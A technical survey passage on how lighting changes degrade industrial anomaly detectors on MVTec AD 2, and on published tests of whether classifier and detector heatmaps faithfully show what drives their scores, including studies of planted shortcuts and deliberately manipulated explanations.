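Lighting changes as lamps age and sunlight comes in through windows. Much of the recent work on changed conditions uses a dataset that Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues introduced in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025). It has more than 8,000 images in eight categories, including transparent and overlapping objects and very small defects. The best detectors scored below 60% on its main localization measure, AU-PRO, which averages the overlap with each defective region over a range of cut-offs. *SuperAD* (2025) lists at least four kinds of lighting for every category: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources.

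The training images all have regular lighting. One secret test set also has regular lighting, and a second shows the same scenes under lighting drawn at random from all the conditions. The gap between the two results therefore comes from the lighting, not from harder defects. The gap probably understates the effect of changed lighting, since some images in the second set also have regular lighting. MVTec keeps the masks for both sets private and scores submissions on its own server.

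Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report the results of a competition on these two sets. They used a pixel F1, which required each entrant to choose a cut-off for turning the map into a yes-or-no outline. They note that researchers often ignore this step, although every factory needs it. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, repeat the dataset paper's AU-PRO figures, which don't require choosing a cut-off. All values are percentages, and the AU-PRO figures are for images of 512 by 512 pixels.

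| Detector | Pixel F1, regular light | Pixel F1, mixed light | AU-PRO, regular light | AU-PRO, mixed light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 41.9 | 35.8 |
| EfficientAD (a fast student–teacher detector) | 15.4 | 8.0 | 40.0 | 25.3 |
| MSFlow (a normalizing flow) | 21.8 | 9.0 | not listed | not listed |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | not listed | not listed |
| ISVL, the competition's winner | 53.8 | 51.4 | not listed | not listed |

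PatchCore's pixel F1 hardly changes with the light because it is already close to zero. Its AU-PRO is slightly better than EfficientAD's under regular light and much better under mixed light. PatchCore's maps therefore seem to rank the pixels reasonably well, and the low F1 seems to come mostly from the cut-off. The two measures may come from different image sizes, which could explain some of the contrast. MSFlow gets worse on both measures under mixed light, and *SuperAD* reports a relative drop of 51.1% in its AU-PRO.

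The memory-bank method itself works quite well under the lighting. SuperAD stores patch features much as PatchCore does, but takes them from DINOv2, a newer and larger pretrained network, and needs no training of its own. Other leading entries were trained on images altered to imitate changes in lighting.

Some of the leading entries also clean up their maps afterwards. ISVL reshapes the marked regions, and RoBiS refines them with a second network. This brings the maps closer to the annotators' masks but doesn't change what the detector responds to, so the cleaned maps may be more plausible but less faithful to the detector.

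Liang and Osorio Rivera examined each lighting condition separately, using a detector called INP-Former. The detector summarizes each test image in a few typical normal features, called prototypes, and rebuilds the image's features from them. The anomaly map is the difference between the original and rebuilt features, and the anomaly score is the mean of the top 1% of the map. INP-Former's detection AUROC is 99.7 on the original MVTec AD and 63.4 on the public test images of MVTec AD 2.

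They compared versions with one and six prototypes. Underexposure worsened detection and localization in both versions, while overexposure changed little. Under another lighting change, the six-prototype version lost 1.7 points of detection AUROC and 9.3 points of localization AU-PRO, while the one-prototype version lost 5.1 points of AUROC and 4.3 points of AU-PRO. Evidently, a detector's image scores can stay almost as accurate while its maps get worse, even though it computes the scores from the maps.

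The most striking case is an extra lighting condition that exists only for vials. With six prototypes, detection AUROC rose from 82.7 to 94.7, while AU-PRO fell from 66.0 to 52.8. One would expect this pattern from a shortcut, for instance if the new light put more glare on the defective vials. But each condition has only 15 defective images and between 4 and 12 good ones per category, and the researchers trained each version once, so the pattern may be due to chance. Someone would have to look at the maps to find out whether the model used a shortcut.

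Changes to a specific part of an image are easier to catch. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of the original MVTec AD with random textures as backgrounds. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points on it, and the effect was especially noticeable in the corners of the images. An operator who sees red in a corner of the heatmap where there is no product can guess that the background caused it.

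Lighting changes will continue to get attention because the 2026 edition of the competition uses MVTec AD 2 again, according to *SuperADD* (2026), one of the entries. The dataset would also allow a direct test of what drives the scores under a new light, which a comparison with masks can't provide. It shows the same scene under several lamps, so one could subtract the raw anomaly map under regular light from the map under a new one. Because the product is the same in both, the difference is the detector's response to the light.

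## Tests of heatmaps on image classifiers

Researchers have run several direct tests of what drives image classifiers' heatmaps. Some classifiers compute their own maps, much as PatchCore does, and others need post-hoc attribution. The tests described here date from 2018 to 2023, so their networks are now old.

### A box around the bird's head

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a prototype network of the kind Rudin recommends and a close relative of PatchCore. It compares each patch feature of a picture with stored prototypes, which are patch features from training pictures. If d is the distance between a patch feature and a prototype, their similarity is

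log((d + 1) / (d + η)),

where η is a tiny constant that keeps the value finite. For each prototype, the largest similarity in the grid goes into a weighted sum that decides the class. To show the user where the match is, the software enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the picture and draws a box around the highest values.

The similarity can depend on pixels outside the box, because the patch feature depends on its whole receptive field, which can be much larger. A user will naturally assume that the similarity comes from what is inside the box. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this assumption by changing only the pixels outside the box. For each test picture, they found the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around the top 10% of its map. They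 then used gradients to make small changes to the other pixels over 40 steps to lower that similarity.

The table shows results for ProtoPNet and three related classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species. The change in the box is the share of the two boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

| Classifier | Drop in highest similarity | Change in the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
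|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The drop in similarity is the clearest evidence, because it would be zero if only the pixels in the box mattered. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because a change outside the box around the head may disturb a different prototype that matches the tail, and the classifier can then make a mistake even if the first box was right. The search also looks for harmful changes, so 23.7% measures how much the surroundings can matter, which may be far more than they usually do.

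When Sacha and colleagues built ProtoPNet on VGG16 instead of ResNet-34, the drop in similarity was only 7.0%, which they attribute to VGG's smaller receptive field.

They also retrained the classifiers to rely less on the surroundings. The network processed each picture a second time with everything outside the highlighted area blanked out, and the loss penalized any difference between the two similarity maps. They combined this with covering random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise. ProtoPNet's drop in similarity shrank to 1.7%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 76.5%. The extra pass made training about 40% longer. The random rectangles alone reduced the drop to 5.0% on birds but made almost no difference on cars.

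### Which pixels are behind the match?

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) deleted the pixels that a map ranked highest, up to 2% of the picture, and measured how much of the similarity remained at the original cell. They stopped at 2% to avoid giving the network pictures too unlike its training data.

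They compared the classifier's own enlarged map with two attribution methods that trace the highest similarity back through the network to the pixels. One was SmoothGrad, multiplied by the pixel values. The other was prototype relevance propagation (PRP), a version of LRP with a special rule for the similarity layer. Their scores convert to the average similarity that remained as the deleted area grew from nothing to 2%, so a lower figure means a more faithful map:

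| Classifier and test pictures | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 71% | 68% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91% | 84% | 71% |

The classifier's own map came last in every row. Deleting the pixels it marked on ProtoTree's bird pictures hardly affected the match. Some of the gap may come from the test, because the attribution methods can pick out scattered pixels, and deleting those may disrupt a network more than deleting one compact patch of the same size. But that wouldn't explain why the enlarged map often missed the bird completely.

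Xu-Darme and colleagues used outlines of the birds to count how often that happened. According to the enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes lay almost entirely on the background, as did 51.9% of the matching patches in test pictures. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%. An engineer who trusted the built-in map would have concluded that ProtoTree recognizes birds by the background, and might have tried to remove a shortcut that wasn't there. Earlier work by Gautam and colleagues had found the opposite problem, that ProtoPNet's imprecise maps can hide a real Clever Hans effect.

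The error in these cases comes from enlarging the similarity grid as though each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it. The grid itself isn't wrong, since ProtoPNet and ProtoTree do use its highest value. Post-hoc attribution can trace a single cell of a built-in map back to the pixels that influenced it.

### A shortcut in the compression

Better tracing wouldn't help much with a cue spread over the whole picture. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, created such a cue by applying heavy JPEG compression to the pictures of 100 of the 200 bird species. The compression is barely visible to a person. Such a difference in compression could easily arise by accident if a dataset combined pictures from two sources.

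ProtoPNet with a ResNet-18 reached 80.2% accuracy when the test pictures of those species were compressed in the same way, and 44.8% when no test pictures were compressed. The pictures of the other 100 species were the same in both tests. If the classifier was equally accurate on both groups of species in the first test, its accuracy on the species whose pictures were no longer compressed fell from about 80% to about 9% in the second.

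On the compressed pictures, the maps looked sensible, matching parts of the test bird to similar parts of the prototype bird, but nothing in them showed that the compression mattered. Randomly compressing half of the training pictures, regardless of species, mostly removed the dependence on compression. Accuracy was then 74.7% on compressed test pictures and 76.3% on uncompressed ones.

### How much of this applies to PatchCore

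PatchCore's red areas could be misplaced for the same reason as ProtoPNet's boxes, since its cells also have wide receptive fields. The size of the error probably differs, though, because ProtoPNet trains its network on class labels, which rewards any cue that helps identify the species, even one at the far edge of a receptive field. PatchCore uses frozen features, with no such training on bottle photographs, and takes them from the middle of the network, while ProtoPNet takes its features from the end.

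Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet did so well because it measures similarity by projecting patch features onto the prototypes. PatchCore uses distance instead, so this result is less reassuring about PatchCore.

ProtoPNet's percentages also don't translate directly into changes in PatchCore's score, because ProtoPNet uses a logarithm to compute similarity from distance. If a patch feature is 0.1 from its prototype, the similarity is 2.40. A 23.7% drop in similarity, to 1.83, almost doubles the distance to 0.19. If the distance starts at 1, the same percentage drop raises it only to 1.43.

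Retraining can't fix a frozen network, but an engineer could narrow the receptive fields by leaving out the later, coarser stage of features. To check whether this is necessary, the engineer could take an image of a rejected bottle, keep the pixels around the map's peak, and replace the rest with the same areas from an image of a good bottle. If the peak value fell, the surroundings had contributed to it. This test needs no artificial noise when the objects are aligned and the light is constant.

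### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A more basic fault in a post-hoc map is that it may barely depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced some or all of a network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap. Because random weights contain nothing learned from training, a heatmap that still looks the same can't have been showing what the network learned.

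Xu-Darme and colleagues left guided backpropagation, and its combination with Grad-CAM, out of their comparison because of that paper's results. Salehi and colleagues had similar doubts about guided backpropagation, despite its good pixel AUROC.

A built-in map passes this test almost automatically, because random weights change the anomaly score, which can't change unless the map does. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the map marks the right pixels. ProtoTree's enlarged maps, for example, often missed the bird even though they also depend on the network's weights.

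### Planting a shortcut and hiding it from the user

An engineer checking a new model usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, whereas Liznerski and colleagues knew about the horse watermark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three kinds of shortcut: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, when the task was to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, they put a hospital tag on every training picture from the youngest group.

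They then checked that the models used the shortcut. They took pictures that a model had assigned to other classes, added the tag, and counted how many the model now assigned to the tagged class. They considered a model to rely on the shortcut if more than 85% switched. In normal models trained for comparison, fewer than 10% switched, whichever shortcut and class they tested.

The table shows the structural similarity between the heatmaps of tagged pictures and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Identical images score 1. The researchers treat values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline picture to the real one.

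| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the normal model than for the one that relied on the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have suspected a shortcut in either case. The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

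The researchers also compared the two models' heatmaps of hand X-rays without a tag, since an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only such pictures. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, which fits the suspicion that its maps depend little on the model, and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the tag. The low figures alone don't establish this, because they mean the two models' maps looked quite different. But an engineer normally has only one model, and separately trained networks may give different maps anyway, so the difference wouldn't necessarily look suspicious.

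Their study with 200 people addresses the question more directly. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were told about possible shortcuts and others weren't. Besides SmoothGrad heatmaps, the study included a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and another that shows the most influential training pictures. A control group saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings for models that relied on a shortcut:

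| What participants saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Dependence on named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The heatmaps helped somewhat. People who saw them gave the faulty models a 3, a point lower than the control group did, and gave normal models a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and few factories would stop a release over it. Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and could test for named concepts clearly rejected the faulty models.

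*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) questions the general conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut, and according to its subtitle, some post-hoc explanations may be effective.

The same design could test built-in maps. One could train a detector on good bottles that all carry a small label, then show people its maps for good bottles without the label. The detector should flag these bottles, and the experiment would test whether people could tell from the maps that the missing label was the reason.

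### Heatmaps made to order

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that someone can also create misleading heatmaps deliberately, by altering a model to produce a chosen heatmap while its predictions stay nearly the same.

They illustrate the idea with a bank that scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. The gradient shows plainly that gender matters most. Now suppose the bank also records taxes, which are always 0.4 times income. It can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the formula, because this is zero for every real applicant. The new formula is

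0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes.

Every applicant gets the same score as before, and women are still at the same disadvantage. But the gradient now makes gender look negligible next to the financial data.

Photographs give a manipulator far more freedom to use this trick. Real pictures make up only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and training determines a model's behaviour only on that fraction. A gradient also measures how the model would respond to pixel changes that never occur in real pictures, and a manipulator can freely choose those responses.

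The researchers trained a copy of a neural network classifier to match the original's outputs while producing a target heatmap in the shape of the number 42. On test pictures of digits, clothes and CIFAR-10 objects, the structural similarity between the copy's heatmaps and the target was about 0.8, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The method worked on LRP as well as on gradients, and a single altered copy gave misleading heatmaps under three gradient methods.

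Anders and colleagues also propose a defence that keeps only the part of the gradient pointing along directions in which real pictures vary. The resulting maps were much harder to manipulate, even when the manipulator trained against the defence. Estimating these directions for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

Anomaly detection changes both the attack and the defence. An altered detector that matches the original only on good bottles may score cracked ones differently, so a buyer with a few cracked bottles could notice. To stay hidden, the manipulator would have to preserve the scores of defects too. For the defence, a factory with only good bottles would estimate the directions from those. Good bottles don't show the change a crack makes, so the defence could remove the part of the gradient that explains the high score.

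### Would a built-in map resist?

Liznerski and colleagues cite this work in the conclusion of their FCDD paper. They expect FCDD to be less vulnerable to such attacks than post-hoc methods because its explanation is tied directly to the anomaly score, but they left the analysis to future work.

Results on ProtoPNet suggest some caution, because they show that a map can be part of the model's calculation and still be easy to move. Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see, and in one case this made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the picture. On 200 correctly classified pictures, the noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches to a new place 99.5% of the time with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% of the time with a ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these figures to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered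 accuracy by about 20 points. The attack changes the picture and not the model, so it doesn't test the conjecture directly.

FCDD has stronger protection against manipulation than ProtoPNet because its cells have to add up to the score. Painting a 42 over the map would change the total unless other cells fell by the same amount. A crack's contribution also can't move to the far corner of the picture, because the receptive fields of the cells there don't include the crack. This second protection depends on small receptive fields, and the widest networks in FCDD's receptive-field experiment would lose it.

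But the total can still be spread over more cells. Suppose a crack adds 6 to the score through four cells of 1.5 each. About 60 cells can react to a pixel near the middle of the picture, so an altered network could in principle give each of them 0.1 instead, which would keep the score the same but turn the bright spot into a faint haze.

Detectors that use the largest value of the map as the score give a manipulator more freedom to change the map. If the peak is 10, they could raise another area to 9.9 without affecting the score, and the operator would see two red spots instead of one. PatchCore has a different safeguard because its network is public. A buyer can find any alteration by comparing the weights with the published copy. This check isn't possible for FCDD's own trained layers, which have no public original.

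The conjecture would be fairly easy to test with the method Anders and colleagues used. One would train a copy of FCDD to keep its scores on good and defective products while pushing its map towards a chosen picture, then do the same for the gradient map of the same detector. One would then compare how close each map gets to the picture before the scores start to change.
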